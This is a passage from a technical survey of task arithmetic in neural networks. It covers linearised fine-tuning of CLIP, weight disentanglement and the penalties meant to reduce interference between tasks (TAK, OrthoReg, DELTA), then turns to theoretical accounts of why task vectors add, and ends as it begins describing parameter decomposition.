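The linearised model touches the real network at the checkpoint, much as a tangent line touches a curve. The neural tangent kernel measures how much learning from one input x′ changes this model's output on another input x:

k(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀)ᵀ∇f(x′; θ₀)

A training step on x′ moves the weights along the gradient ∇f(x′; θ₀), so it changes the output on x in proportion to the kernel k(x, x′). For f = wx, the kernel is x·x′, so a step that raises the output at x = 1 by 1 also raises the output at x = 2 by 2. If the outputs on two inputs depend on entirely different weights, the kernel between them is zero, and training on one doesn't change the output on the other.

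After fine-tuning, the linearised model's output on x is the pretrained output plus a weighted sum of the kernel values between x and the training examples. Two tasks therefore combine perfectly in a linearised model if the kernel is zero between every input of one task and every input of the other.

The first-order expansion becomes exact for infinitely wide networks. For a real network, its accuracy depends on how far fine-tuning moves the weights.

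### Linearising fine-tuned CLIP models

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues fine-tuned three sizes of CLIP on the eight image tasks from the original task-arithmetic experiments. They then applied each task vector to the linearised model, a step they call post-hoc linearisation. If fine-tuning had stayed in the region where the network is linear, the linearised model would have performed as well as the fine-tuned one.

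At every size, linearisation made the fine-tuned models much less accurate on their own tasks. The paper shows these accuracies in charts, but rough values can be calculated from the table below. Mean single-task accuracy fell from about 93% to 70% for ViT-B/32 and from about 96% to 84% for ViT-L/14. So fine-tuning moves CLIP's weights far enough for the higher-order terms to affect accuracy.

Those terms might be needed to learn each task but not to combine tasks. To check this, the researchers added all eight task vectors in both kinds of model, tuning the scaling coefficient λ separately for each. The table also includes models fine-tuned in linearised form from the start. "Normalised" accuracy is relative to the same kind of model with only one task vector. In the subtraction columns, a lower score means the model forgot more of the target task while keeping at least 95% of its ImageNet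 accuracy.

| Model | ViT-B/32, addition | Normalised | Subtraction | ViT-L/14, addition | Normalised | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 48.4% | – | 48.4% | 64.4% | – | 64.4% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 71.4% | 76.5% | 24.0% | 85.1% | 88.8% | 18.0% |
| Post-hoc linearisation | 57.1% | 81.9% | 14.8% | 75.2% | 90.0% | 12.1% |
| Linearised fine-tuning | 76.5% | 85.4% | 10.9% | 88.5% | 93.5% | 7.9% |

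Post-hoc linearisation lowered the accuracy of the combined ViT-B/32 model by 14 points. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues conclude that task arithmetic in ordinary models also uses the nonlinear part of the network, which rules out the simple explanation. But accuracy on the individual tasks fell by about 23 points, which could by itself explain the combined model's drop, so the result does not show that nonlinearity helps task vectors to combine.

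They also take the linearised models' higher normalised accuracy as a sign that their task vectors interfere less. This measure favours models that learned less from fine-tuning. The unchanged pretrained ViT-B/32 would already have a normalised accuracy of about 69% relative to the post-hoc linearised models, but only 52% relative to the ordinary ones. Measured by the share of the fine-tuning gain that remains after the task vectors are added, post-hoc linearisation does worse than ordinary fine-tuning (about 41% against 51%), while linearised fine-tuning does better than both (68%). The same order holds for the two larger models.

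Subtracting task vectors gives clearer evidence. It reduced accuracy on the target task more in the post-hoc linearised models than in the ordinary models, with a similar drop in accuracy on ImageNet.

### Weight disentanglement and its error

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues argue that task arithmetic requires only weight disentanglement. Their general definition, for any number of task vectors with coefficients λ_t, is

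f(x; θ₀ + Σ λ_tτ_t) = Σ g_t(x; λ_tτ_t) + g₀(x)

Each g_t must be zero outside task t's inputs, and g₀ must be zero on the inputs of every task.

To measure how far a model is from this ideal, they define the disentanglement error for two tasks:

ξ(λ₁, λ₂) = Σ_t E_{x from task t} [ dist( f(x; θ₀ + λ_tτ_t), f(x; θ₀ + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂) ) ]

The distance is 1 if the two models predict different classes and 0 if they agree. If adding the second task vector changes the predicted class for 5% of task 1's images, and adding the first changes it for 10% of task 2's images, the error is 0.15 out of a maximum of 2.

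They computed the error for coefficients between −3 and 3, using 2,048 test images from each dataset. The ordinary ViT-B/32 had a low error only in a small region around the pretrained weights, and the error rose when both coefficients exceeded 1. This fits the earlier finding that task arithmetic usually works best with coefficients below 1. Larger models had larger regions of low error, and linearising a model also enlarged its region.

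The error can be low even when the edited model performs poorly. If the task vectors change few of the model's predictions, the error is low whether or not they improve its performance, and it is exactly zero when both coefficients are zero. The measure also does not separate two causes of failure. One task vector may directly change the output on the other task's inputs, or the two weight changes may interact.

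### Interference in a linear model

Linearity removes the interaction but not the direct effect. In a linearised model, adding τ₂ to a model that already contains τ₁ changes the output by

∇f(x; θ₀)ᵀτ₂

Unless this expression is zero on task 1's inputs, the second task vector still changes the network's output on them, whatever the size of τ₁. The earlier example f = wx failed in this way. Linearity is also not necessary to satisfy the definition, since each g_t can be any function of its task vector.

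Spillover can ruin a real linearised model, as happened when Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues repeated the addition test starting from random weights instead of pretrained ones. The linearised ViT-B/32 models reached a mean accuracy of 27.8% on their own tasks, but the model with all eight task vectors scored 3.8%, no better than the random network's 5.3%. Ordinary models also failed, falling from 48.5% to 5.5%. Weight disentanglement must therefore come largely from pretraining.

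The kernel's eigenfunctions, which are patterns of output change across the inputs, give some indication of what pretraining changes. If each task uses only patterns that vanish on the other tasks' inputs, a linearised model has no spillover. In the pretrained ViT-B/32, the patterns used for a set of satellite photographs were much stronger on those photographs than on pictures of cars. Before pretraining, this difference was much smaller. The researchers estimated the patterns from only 200 images per dataset.

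### Fine-tuning the linearised model

Post-hoc linearisation uses task vectors that were trained for a different model. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues therefore also fine-tuned the linearised model itself, with the same data and training settings. This recovered most of the lost single-task accuracy, bringing it to about 90% for ViT-B/32. The regions of low disentanglement error remained as large as after post-hoc linearisation.

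Across the three models, addition improved by 3.4 to 5.8 points over ordinary fine-tuning, and subtraction left target accuracy 7.9 to 13.1 points lower. The improvement in addition was smallest for the largest model. The researchers suggest that each weight in a larger model has to move less to fit the same data, so ordinary fine-tuning stays closer to the linear approximation.

The difference is far larger when λ is 1 and each task vector is added in full. In *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature*, Porrello, Buzzega and colleagues (2026) made this comparison on the same eight tasks. The linearised ViT-L/14 scored 88.0%, the same as with a tuned coefficient. The ordinary model fell from 84.5% to 45.3%, well below the pretrained model's 65.0%. Tuning the coefficient therefore hides much of the nonlinearity by keeping the combined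 model close to the pretrained model.

But linearised training doesn't always help. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues also tested an image classifier pretrained on ImageNet labels rather than captions. Linearised fine-tuning raised its normalised accuracy from 52.2% to 66.1% but lowered its actual accuracy after addition from 54.9% to 41.8%, because the linearised model learned the individual tasks poorly.

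Linearising a network also makes it slower to run, because every forward pass must compute derivatives along with the usual activations. A linearised model takes two to three times as long to run as an ordinary one, and training it needs about twice the computation and memory. *Model Merging* points out that the method changes how developers fine-tune, so it can't improve models they have already trained.

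### Fine-tuning only the attention layers

Another approach, which takes less compute, is to train only a part of the network that behaves almost linearly. In *Fine-Tuning Attention Modules Only*, Jin, Hou and colleagues (2024) update the query, key, value and output matrices of a transformer and leave everything else at its pretrained value. Post-hoc linearisation reduced the single-task accuracy of these models less than that of fully fine-tuned ones.

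After the task vectors were added, ViT-B/32 scored 78.4% with attention-only fine-tuning, 76.3% with linearised fine-tuning and 70.0% with ordinary fine-tuning. On seven language tasks with Flan-T5-base, the mean scores were 85.3%, 77.8% and 73.2%, respectively. Attention-only fine-tuning also avoids computing derivatives in the finished model.

These good scores depend on a tuned coefficient. When Porrello and colleagues set λ to 1, the attention-only ViT-B/32 scored 22.5%, worse than the fully fine-tuned model's 32.0%. Jin and colleagues ran their linearisation test on one task vector at a time. A sum of eight orthogonal task vectors of equal length is about 2.8 times as long as each one, so it can leave the region where they found the model to be nearly linear. There is also no special reason to expect attention layers to be linear in their weights, because they multiply the query and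 key matrices together.

### Penalising changes on other tasks' inputs

In a linearised model, the spillover from a task vector has an exact formula, so training can penalise it directly. Let J(x) be the matrix of first derivatives of all the model's outputs on x. Adding τ₂ in full changes the outputs by J(x)τ₂, and the mean squared change over task 1's inputs is

τ₂ᵀG₁τ₂, where G₁ is the mean of J(x)ᵀJ(x)

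An earlier method, τJp by Yoshida and colleagues (2025), calculates this penalty from the other tasks' data during training. Porrello and colleagues' method, TAK, avoids sharing that data because it needs only the matrix G from each of the other tasks.

The full matrix is too large to store. For a single layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, it has a trillion entries. TAK uses the KFAC approximation, which treats each layer separately and replaces its part of G with two matrices of a million entries each. One records how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other how strongly the network's outputs depend on the layer's outputs. TAK then combines the matrices of all the other tasks into a single pair per layer, so the resources needed for training do not grow with the number of tasks. Computing the matrices for all eight image tasks took about four minutes.

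With λ = 1, the penalty raised the linearised ViT-B/32's accuracy after addition from 76.7% to 85.8%, and its normalised accuracy from 87.2% to 97.6%. Single-task accuracy therefore stayed at about 88%. Both models are exactly linear in their weights, so the improvement must come from less spillover rather than greater linearity. After subtraction, the penalty also improved forgetting, cutting accuracy on the target task from 9.3% to 3.4%.

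TAK was less effective on language tasks. With tuned coefficients, it raised T5-base's accuracy after addition from 76.9% to 78.7%, while τJp reached 81.3% by using the other tasks' data.

The formula is only approximate for ordinary models, but the penalty still helped when Porrello and colleagues combined it with attention-only training. For ViT-B/32, accuracy rose from 78.2% to 83.1% with a tuned coefficient, and from 22.5% to 60.3% with full addition (λ = 1). Reducing spillover therefore recovers much of the accuracy lost under full addition, but the result is still 23 points below that with a tuned coefficient.

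### Making the weight updates orthogonal

In *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) propose that weight disentanglement comes from what they call task-feature specialisation. Each column of a layer's weight matrix handles one internal feature. If recognising cars and recognising handwritten digits rely on different features, fine-tuning on digits changes only columns that have no effect on cars. They prove that this specialisation is enough for weight disentanglement, assuming the network is linear in its weights.

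According to their theory, specialisation should also make the columns for different tasks orthogonal. In a pretrained CLIP ViT-B/16, the angles between columns cluster around 90 degrees. This is weak evidence of specialisation, because random columns with this many entries would usually be within a few degrees of 90 too, and networks with random weights cannot do task arithmetic.

Tasks often share features in practice, so the researchers do not try to enforce specialisation itself. Their method, OrthoReg, adds a penalty for each layer's weight update ΔW:

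‖ΔWᵀΔW − I‖²

The penalty is smallest when the columns of the update are orthogonal and have length 1. This does not guarantee that two tasks' updates are orthogonal to each other. If both tasks had the same update, the penalty could be zero for each while the two interfered as much as possible. In the experiments, though, training with OrthoReg lowered the cosine similarities between different task vectors.

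For ordinary fine-tuning of ViT-B/32, OrthoReg raised accuracy after addition from 70.3% to 73.4% and normalised accuracy from 77.6% to 93.9%. Most of the rise in normalised accuracy comes from weaker individual models, because single-task accuracy, estimated from these figures, fell from about 91% to 78%. Likewise, the best ViT-B/32 result, 80.9% with attention-only training, has a normalised accuracy of 99.8% but an estimated single-task accuracy of only about 81%.

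Liu and colleagues describe a normalised accuracy of 100% as ideal disentanglement achieved in practice, but a penalty so strong that the model learned nothing would also reach 100%. The gains in actual accuracy after addition, which range from 0.9 to 4.2 points across the models and training methods, are better evidence that OrthoReg helps.

### Training an ordinary model to imitate a linearised one

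Sommariva, Morandi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Linearized Behavior into Non-Linear Fine-Tuning for Effective Task Arithmetic*, use a linearised model only during training. Their method, DELTA, works as follows:

1. Start an ordinary "student" and a linearised "teacher" from the same pretrained weights, and train both on the task.
2. At each step, choose a random coefficient between 0.5 and 1, and multiply both models' task vectors by it.
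3. Train the student to match the teacher's activations in the last hidden layer at that point.
4. Apply a penalty like TAK's to both models throughout.
5. Discard the teacher at the end.

Scaling the task vectors in step 2 encourages the student's outputs to change linearly throughout the second half of the path from the pretrained weights. The penalty uses general images or text instead of the other tasks' data, so developers do not need to know in advance which tasks they will combine.

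The table gives Sommariva and colleagues' results for ViT-B/32 on the eight image tasks. TaLoS, another low-compute alternative to linearised training, updates only weights to which the outputs are insensitive across tasks.

| Training method | Addition, λ = 1 | Addition, tuned λ | Target accuracy after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.0% | 73.5% | 20.4% |
| Attention only | 22.5% | 78.2% | 16.7% |
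| TaLoS | 53.3% | 77.9% | 18.4% |
| Linearised | 77.4% | 78.9% | 9.3% |
| Linearised, with τJp | 85.0% | 85.6% | 3.0% |
| Linearised, with TAK | 86.0% | 86.1% | 2.8% |
| DELTA | 88.3% | 88.3% | 9.6% |

DELTA gives the best results for addition and needs no tuning of λ, although the finished model is an ordinary network. The student also beat its teacher after merging, probably because it learned the individual tasks better. On subtraction, DELTA is much worse than the two penalised linearised methods. The finished model needs no more resources to run than usual, but training takes three times as long and needs twice the memory.

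To check whether the student had become linear, the researchers compared the mean activations of the eight fine-tuned models with those of a single model with their averaged weights. A linear model would show no difference. DELTA's difference was close to zero and far smaller than that of ordinary fine-tuning. But averaging the weights moves the model much less far from the checkpoint than adding all eight weight changes in full, so this test does not show that the student is linear when the changes are added.

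Sommariva and colleagues also trained students with only one of DELTA's two main parts, either imitation of the teacher or the penalty. Imitation made the students more linear, while the penalty better confined each task vector's effect to its own task. When task vectors were added, the students trained with only the penalty came closer to the full method's accuracy. This suggests that reducing spillover between tasks matters more for task arithmetic than making the network linear.

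In a preliminary test on language models, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of the 1-billion-weight Llama 3.2, one for helpfulness and one to control the length of its answers. When they combined the two task vectors in different proportions, imitation gave nearly the same trade-off in reward scores as linearised training, but the resulting models ranked pairs of answers correctly slightly less often.

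Developers have to train linearity in, so ordinary networks are only partly linear. If ordinary fine-tuning already kept CLIP in a region where it is linear, training the linearised model would produce almost the same task vectors, and full addition would work equally well with both. Much of the remaining gain comes from removing spillover, which can be just as harmful in a perfectly linear network.

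## What theory proves, and how far from a checkpoint it holds

Fine-tuning usually moves a network out of the region where it is linear in its weights, yet adding task vectors still works to some extent. One explanation that doesn't assume linearity treats a task vector as an approximate gradient of the task's loss.

### Task vectors as gradients

Suppose fine-tuning consists of a single step of gradient descent on all of a task's data, with learning rate η. If g₁ and g₂ are the gradients of two tasks' losses at the pretrained weights, the task vectors are −ηg₁ and −ηg₂. Adding them with a scaling coefficient λ gives

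θ₀ + λ(τ₁ + τ₂) = θ₀ − λη(g₁ + g₂)

One step of joint training on both tasks, with learning rate λη, ends at the same point. This holds for any network, however nonlinear, because the equation describes only where the weights end up, not what the network computes there.

When two task vectors each come from a single gradient descent step, a cosine near zero between them indicates little interference. Task 1's vector is then τ₁ = −ηg₁, where g₁ is the gradient of its loss at the checkpoint and η is the learning rate. To first order, adding τ₂ changes task 1's loss by g₁·τ₂ = −(τ₁·τ₂)/η, which is zero if the task vectors are orthogonal. After many steps, a task vector is no longer proportional to the gradient at the checkpoint, so this argument fails.

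The match with joint training ends at the second step. In joint training, each task's first step changes the gradient that the other task sees next, and separate fine-tuning leaves this out. If H₁ and H₂ are the Hessians of the two losses and λ = 1, the gap after two steps is approximately

θ_sum − θ_joint ≈ −η²(H₁g₂ + H₂g₁)

In the earlier example, f = wx starts at w = 1, and the best weight is 2 for task 1 and 3 for task 2. With half the squared error as the loss and η = 0.1, adding the task vectors and training jointly both give w = 1.9 after one step. After two steps, adding the task vectors gives 2.47 and joint training gives 2.35. At convergence, they give 4 and 2.8, respectively. The model is exactly linear in its weight, so the whole gap comes from the curvature of the loss.

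*On Task Vectors and Gradients* (Zhou, Solombrino et al., 2025) proves the general version for any number of tasks and steps. Its bound on the second-order term grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so halving the learning rate and doubling the steps does not tighten it. The bound also contains the cube of a product over layers, where each factor is the most that a layer can stretch a vector. For ten layers that can each double a vector's length, this cube is about a billion, so the bound is of little use for a real network.

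The bounds also contain a mistake. The proof takes the second derivatives of a ReLU network's output with respect to its weights to be zero, because the network is piecewise linear. But it is piecewise linear in its input, and weights in different layers still multiply each other. *How Fine-Tuning Allows for Effective Meta-Learning* (2021) gives the second-order remainder for a two-layer network, which includes a term that multiplies the changes in the two layers. That term remains even when the activation function has no curvature. The basic result that the gap is second-order in η does not depend on these bounds.

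In experiments on seven image datasets, merging models after one epoch of fine-tuning worked about as well as merging them after full training. Gradients from the first five epochs had cosine similarities above 0.8 with the first epoch's gradient, so early training largely sets the direction of a task vector. But the theorem's exact result does not cover these one-epoch models, because an "epoch" in the theorem is one gradient step on all the data, while an ordinary epoch on 50,000 images in batches of 128 takes about 390 steps.

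This result also doesn't cover Adam, the type of optimiser most often used, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. Adam's first step moves every weight by about the same amount, whatever the size of its gradient. If two tasks have gradients of 10 and −1 for some weight, joint training follows their sum and moves the weight, but the steps from training on each task separately cancel when added.

Task arithmetic did not closely approximate full joint training in the eight-task experiment of Ilharco and colleagues, where it scored about eight points lower. *On Task Vectors and Gradients* follows an earlier method by some of the same researchers that narrows the gap by alternating short periods of fine-tuning with merging. For a fixed amount of training, merging more often gave better results. With one gradient step between merges, the method becomes joint training.

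### Conditions for adding and subtracting

In *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025), Li, Zhang and colleagues prove results that still hold when fine-tuning runs to convergence, without assuming that the weights stay near the checkpoint or that the network is linear.

The model is a transformer with one layer and one attention head. Each task has two classes and its own pattern, a unit vector μ. An input contains some tokens equal to μ, some equal to −μ, and others that are irrelevant. The label depends on whether μ or −μ is more common. The similarity of two tasks is α = μ₁·μ₂, which is positive for aligned tasks, zero for unrelated ones and negative for contradictory ones.

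A simplified calculation shows where their conditions come from. Suppose each task vector makes the model respond to its own pattern, so that τ₁ + λτ₂ makes it respond to μ₁ + λμ₂. Its scores on the two patterns are then

task 1: 1 + λα  task 2: α + λ

If a score of at least 1 counts as success, both tasks succeed when α ≥ 0 and λ ≥ 1 − α. Aligned tasks need less of the second vector because the first also raises the second task's score. Contradictory tasks cannot both succeed, since any positive λ lowers the first task's score below 1. The theorem for the real, nonlinear model gives the same condition, apart from a small error allowance.

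Li and colleagues tested this on an image transformer that classified coloured digits as odd or even. In task 1, 95% of odd digits were red and 95% of even ones were green. In different versions of task 2, the link between colour and label was absent, similar or reversed. They added task 1's vector in full and multiplied task 2's by λ, trying values from −1 to 2. The table shows accuracy on each task at the best λ for keeping both tasks, and at the best λ for keeping only task 1.

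| Tasks | Estimated α | λ to keep both | Task 1 | Task 2 | λ to keep only task 1 | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 0.16 | 1.4 | 91.8% | 88.4% | −0.6 | 95.0% | 50.3% |
| Aligned | 0.89 | 0.2 | 95.6% | 92.5% | 0 | 95.2% | 90.5% |
| Contradictory | −0.85 | 0.6 | 79.5% | 62.5% | −1.0 | 94.2% | 5.0% |

The pattern matches the theory. However, the theorem on forgetting is weaker than it sounds, because for unrelated tasks it covers every λ ≤ 0, including λ = 0, where the model does not include task 2's vector and so has nothing to forget. The digit experiment has the same weakness.

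Li and colleagues tested forgetting in a real language model, Phi-1.5. They first trained it on two Harry Potter books and *Pride and Prejudice*, then subtracted the task vector for the first Harry Potter book. The overlap between the model's text and the original fell by 37% for that book, 35% for the second Harry Potter book and 15% for *Pride and Prejudice*. Although subtraction damaged both of the other tasks, it did more damage to the more similar one, as predicted.

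They also prove that task vectors can combine to solve a new task whose pattern partly overlaps the old ones. On coloured digits, coefficients of 1.2 and −0.6 gave 91.7% accuracy on a new task, close to the 92.2% from fine-tuning on it directly. But these coefficients fail one of the theorem's conditions, which requires a sum to exceed 1, because the researchers' similarity estimates put that sum at about 0.51. They treat the condition as met by lowering the threshold to 0.22, arguing that real classifiers may need a smaller margin than the theory requires.

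The "pretrained" model in the proof has small random weights, yet Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that adding task vectors fails for CLIP without pretraining. The inputs probably explain this apparent conflict. The theory's tokens already represent each task by a separate direction, whereas a real network has to learn to separate tasks in its earlier layers. The theorems therefore describe what happens once pretraining has separated the tasks, and they leave out interactions between the layers of a deep transformer.

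### The low-rank account

Task vectors may also combine because each one affects a layer through only a few directions of its input. *Model Merging*, like the work on singular vectors described earlier, finds that the change in each layer's matrix is close to low-rank. A rank-one change uvᵀ has no effect on an input orthogonal to v.

A rank-16 change to a layer with 4,096 inputs responds only to the part of an input that lies in a 16-dimensional subspace. For a random input, that part contains on average 16/4,096, or 0.4%, of the squared length. Seven such changes from other tasks would together respond to at most 2.7% on average. A full-rank change responds to every input direction.

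This calculation assumes that tasks use random directions, and related tasks do not.

Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori (2026), in *Low-Rank Bias, Weight Decay, and Model Merging in Neural Networks*, replace random directions with an explicit assumption: inputs from different tasks are nearly orthogonal. They add the entire weights of two trained networks, not task vectors. For a network with one hidden ReLU layer, the proof works as follows:

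1. Each gradient step changes a neuron's incoming weights by a combination of the training inputs.
2. Weight decay gradually removes the random starting weights.
3. What remains lies almost entirely in the span of the task's own inputs, so it hardly responds to inputs from the other task.

If all inputs have length 1, the response of one network's hidden layer W to an input x′ from the other task satisfies

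‖Wx′‖ ≤ ‖W₀x′‖(1 − ηγ)ᵗ + ε/γ

Here W₀ holds the starting weights, γ is the strength of weight decay, t is the number of steps and ε is the largest dot product between inputs from different tasks. With the settings in the synthetic experiments (η = 1, γ = 0.0001 and 100,000 steps), the first term shrinks to about 0.00005 of its starting size, but the second term is 10,000ε. Random unit vectors with 1,000 entries have dot products of around 0.03, which makes the bound about 300. So the guarantee is useful only when inputs from different tasks are almost exactly orthogonal, although actual interference may be far below the bound.

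The experiments used inputs that were exactly orthogonal between the two tasks. For pictures of clothing, the researchers added 784 zeros after each image in one task and before each image in the other, so that no position was nonzero in both. Adding the weights of two networks, each with two hidden layers, then preserved performance on both tasks. Adding the weights failed when weight decay was too weak or when both networks had learned the same kind of task on overlapping inputs.

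This merging proof needs only orthogonal inputs and does not rely on the weights having low rank. Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori show separately that weight decay lowers the rank of the weights. They also observe that the rank is low by the time merging works, but this is only a correlation.

Task vectors have an advantage here because they subtract out the starting weights, so weight decay isn't needed to remove them. For this shallow network, if the inputs are exactly orthogonal and training uses plain gradient descent, task vectors add exactly even though the network is nonlinear. The argument does not extend easily to deeper ReLU networks, because activations after a ReLU are never negative and so tend to point in similar directions. Two orthogonal inputs passed through a wide layer with random weights and a ReLU have outputs with a cosine similarity of about 0.32. The proof for deep networks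 therefore covers only linear ones.

### Recovering a forgotten task

If a task corresponded to a fixed set of directions in weight space, those directions should remain useful as the weights move. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026), in *Recoverable but Not Stationary*, tested this by making networks forget a task and learn it again:

1. Train a network on several tasks together.
2. Continue training on one task until the network gets much worse at another.
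3. Train briefly on the original mixture, and record how the weights move as the forgotten task returns.

They call the total movement in step 3 the recovery displacement. They compared it with the "task plane", the few directions that account for most of the variation in the task's gradients across batches of data.

The first network was a small transformer with about 500,000 weights, trained to copy, reverse, sort and add digits. Each task's gradients lay mostly in 2 to 8 directions. The planes of different tasks had an average overlap of 0.11, against 0.00006 for random planes, which contradicts the idea that tasks overlap only by chance. Forgetting occurred even when the overlap was below 0.10. Training on one task lowered accuracy on the worst-affected other task by 56 to 95 percentage points.

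When the weights could move freely, 100 steps of recovery raised accuracy on the forgotten task to 30%. When every step was confined to the task plane measured at the start of recovery, accuracy reached only 10%, and with the plane from before forgetting it reached 7%. The plane also turned during training. After 100 steps, its overlap with the original plane had fallen from 1 to between 0.12 and 0.17. Some of this fall may be noise, because the starting value of 1 compares the plane with itself, while estimates from different batches would differ even if the weights did not change.

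They repeated the test on DistilGPT-2 and GPT-2, using LoRA and 50 steps of recovery. The directions of the first 10 steps captured about 77% of the squared length of the recovery displacement (one of their tables gives 75%). The local task plane captured 15%, and the plane from before forgetting captured about 2%.

Some of the 77% is expected, because the displacement is the sum of all 50 steps, including the first 10. If the steps were orthogonal and equally long, the first 10 would capture 20%. The actual figure is much higher, so later steps must be smaller or largely repeat earlier directions. The result also can't be used to find useful directions in advance, because they only become available once the recovery has started.

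Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko also compared these subspaces by trying random weight changes of equal size within each and keeping the best one, and by running gradient descent confined to each. The table shows the mean gain in accuracy on the forgotten task, in percentage points.

| Directions allowed | Share of displacement | Best random change | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local task plane | 15% | 2.3 | 5.2 |
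| First 10 recovery steps | 75–77% | 16.5 | 1.2 |
| Whole recovery path | 100% | 13.4 | 1.2 |
| All | 100% | – | 6.0 |

In the language models, random search favours the recovery path, but gradient descent confined to the fixed task plane does almost as well as unrestricted gradient descent. The researchers set the gradient descent result aside as artificial, yet they use the same method to reject a fixed plane in the small transformer. The case against fixed planes is therefore stronger for the small transformer than for the language models.

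### Why the directions drift

Drift in the gradient does not by itself show that a network is nonlinear in its weights. A linear model with squared error could have the loss ½(10x² + y²). At the starting point x = y = 1, the gradient is (10, 1). With a learning rate of 0.05, each step halves x but reduces y by only 5%. After ten steps, x is almost at its minimum but y is not, and the gradient is about (0.01, 0.60). It has turned by more than 80 degrees, although the curvature never changed.

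Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko prove the general statement. For a loss with a constant Hessian H and first gradient g, the movement over T steps lies in the span of

g, Hg, H²g, …, Hᵀ⁻¹g

where the last exponent is T − 1. A single direction can contain this movement only if H maps g to a multiple of itself. In the LoRA experiments, the first four of these vectors captured only about 11% of the recovery displacement. Four may be too few, or the Hessian may change along the way.

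The drift is evidence against treating a task as one permanent direction. A task vector is the total change in weights from one training run that starts at one checkpoint, and learning the same skill from a later checkpoint may require a different change.

### The scale of linearity in a language model

To find how far a linear approximation extends in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with about 500 million weights, Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko added a random change to the weights and then subtracted it. For a change δ, they split the effect on the loss into two parts:

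linear part = ½[L(θ + δ) − L(θ − δ)]

curved part = ½[L(θ + δ) + L(θ − δ) − 2L(θ)]

If the loss is 2.00 at the checkpoint, 1.97 after adding δ and 2.05 after subtracting it, the linear part of the change from adding δ is −0.04 and the curved part is 0.01. The linear part was larger when random changes had a standard deviation of around 0.0001 per weight. Above that scale, the curved part dominated and the changes did damage. On ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, the curved part dominated at every scale.

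Within the linear range, random search can work even in models with many weights. A random change has a typical component of 0.0001 along any one direction, whether the model has a thousand weights or a billion, and keeping the best of many random changes raises that component. Combining the best random versions of the model improved accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, by about 10 points.

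The evidence for low-dimensional task gradients is weaker in larger models. A few dozen gradients from a huge model can appear to occupy few dimensions just because there are so few of them, so the researchers repeated the measurement with random vectors of the same lengths. The real gradients occupied fewer dimensions than the random vectors in the MLP layers of a 3-billion-weight Qwen model, but the two were indistinguishable in the 7-billion-weight model. The researchers also caution that their comparison of planes and paths rests on one family of synthetic tasks and, for LoRA, two pairs of tasks.

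### From a weight change to an activation change

A small weight change δ shifts a layer's activations h by approximately Jδ, where J is the derivative of h with respect to the weights. If the weight change improves performance on a task, adding the average shift to the unchanged model's activations might improve it too. This would connect weight editing to activation steering, which adds a vector to a model's activations while it runs.

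Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko took one gradient step on true and false statements in Qwen2.5-0.5B and measured the average shift in activations at each layer. They also built a steering vector from the difference between the model's mean activations on true and false statements. The cosine between the shift and the steering vector peaked at about 0.58, in layers 19 and 20. Adding the shift to the original model raised accuracy by up to 10 points, and the model responded much as it did to the steering vector.

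A cosine of 0.58 is far above chance for vectors with hundreds of entries, but it means the vectors are about 55 degrees apart, and each accounts for only a third of the other's squared length. The match appeared with a learning rate of 0.0001 and collapsed at 0.001. The result comes from one model and one task.

The researchers then built steering vectors from successful random weight changes, for 14 combinations of model and task. According to the paper's text, these vectors beat random activation vectors of the same length in 9 cases, although its table shows them ahead in all 14. The advantage was sometimes modest. On BoolQ, the smallest Qwen gained 10.7 points with its steering vector and 5.7 with a random activation vector. OLMo-7B gained 1.2 points on BoolQ but lost an average of 17 points on other tasks.

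### Comparing the distances

These results hold at very different distances from the starting weights.

| Result | Where it applies | How far it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Adding task vectors equals joint training | Any network, with plain gradient descent | One step on all the data |
| Task vectors add under conditions on α and λ | One-layer transformer with a separate pattern for each task | Fine-tuning to convergence |
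| Summed weights keep both skills | Shallow ReLU or deep linear networks, with nearly orthogonal inputs | Long training with weight decay |
| A task's main gradient directions stay the same | Small transformer, in experiments | Mostly lost within 100 steps |
| The loss responds linearly to random changes | Qwen2.5-0.5B, on some tasks | About 0.0001 per weight |

Tangent-kernel theory gives a similar trade-off for wide networks near their starting weights. In the two-layer network studied in *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks* (2025), the linearisation error grows with the squared distance from those weights and shrinks with the square root of the width, so moving twice as far with the same error requires 16 times the width.

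Ordinary fine-tuning moves the weights farther from the checkpoint than the local results cover. It takes hundreds or thousands of steps, and in the recovery experiment the network trained for 10,000 steps to forget, 100 times as many as the task plane took to turn. Yu and colleagues found that fine-tuning usually changes individual weights by less than 0.002, but that limit is 20 times the scale at which Qwen's loss was roughly linear.

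That last comparison is only a rough guide, because fine-tuning does not move in random directions. A random change of 0.0001 per weight moves Qwen2.5-0.5B's weights a total distance of about 2.2. Moving the same distance along the gradient would have a linear effect on the loss about 22,000 times larger, and the curvature is probably larger in that direction too. The loss can also be curved where the model's outputs are linear in the weights.

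None of the proofs covers a deep, pretrained transformer after ordinary fine-tuning. The proofs that allow long training assume that the tasks already have separate inputs or patterns, which amounts to assuming much of weight disentanglement. Measurements on real language models don't depend on that assumption, but they show linear behaviour only close to the checkpoint.

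## Decomposing trained weights into additive components

Fine-tuning changes a network's weights only slightly, but testing whether a network splits into parts means running it with most of its weights removed. Parameter decomposition methods are meant to find the parts that the component claim describes. These parts must add up to the trained weights, and on any given input, nearly all of them must be removable in any combination.

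In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) give the example of a network that has learned that the sky is blue. They contend that a single vector in weight space implements this fact, even though the weights that store it may be scattered over many neurons and several layers. Changing the weights along this vector should alter the output on inputs that involve the fact, while removing the vector should have no effect on any other input.

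### Attribution-based decomposition

The method in that paper, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), starts with a set of candidate components, each as large as the whole network. Training repeats these steps:

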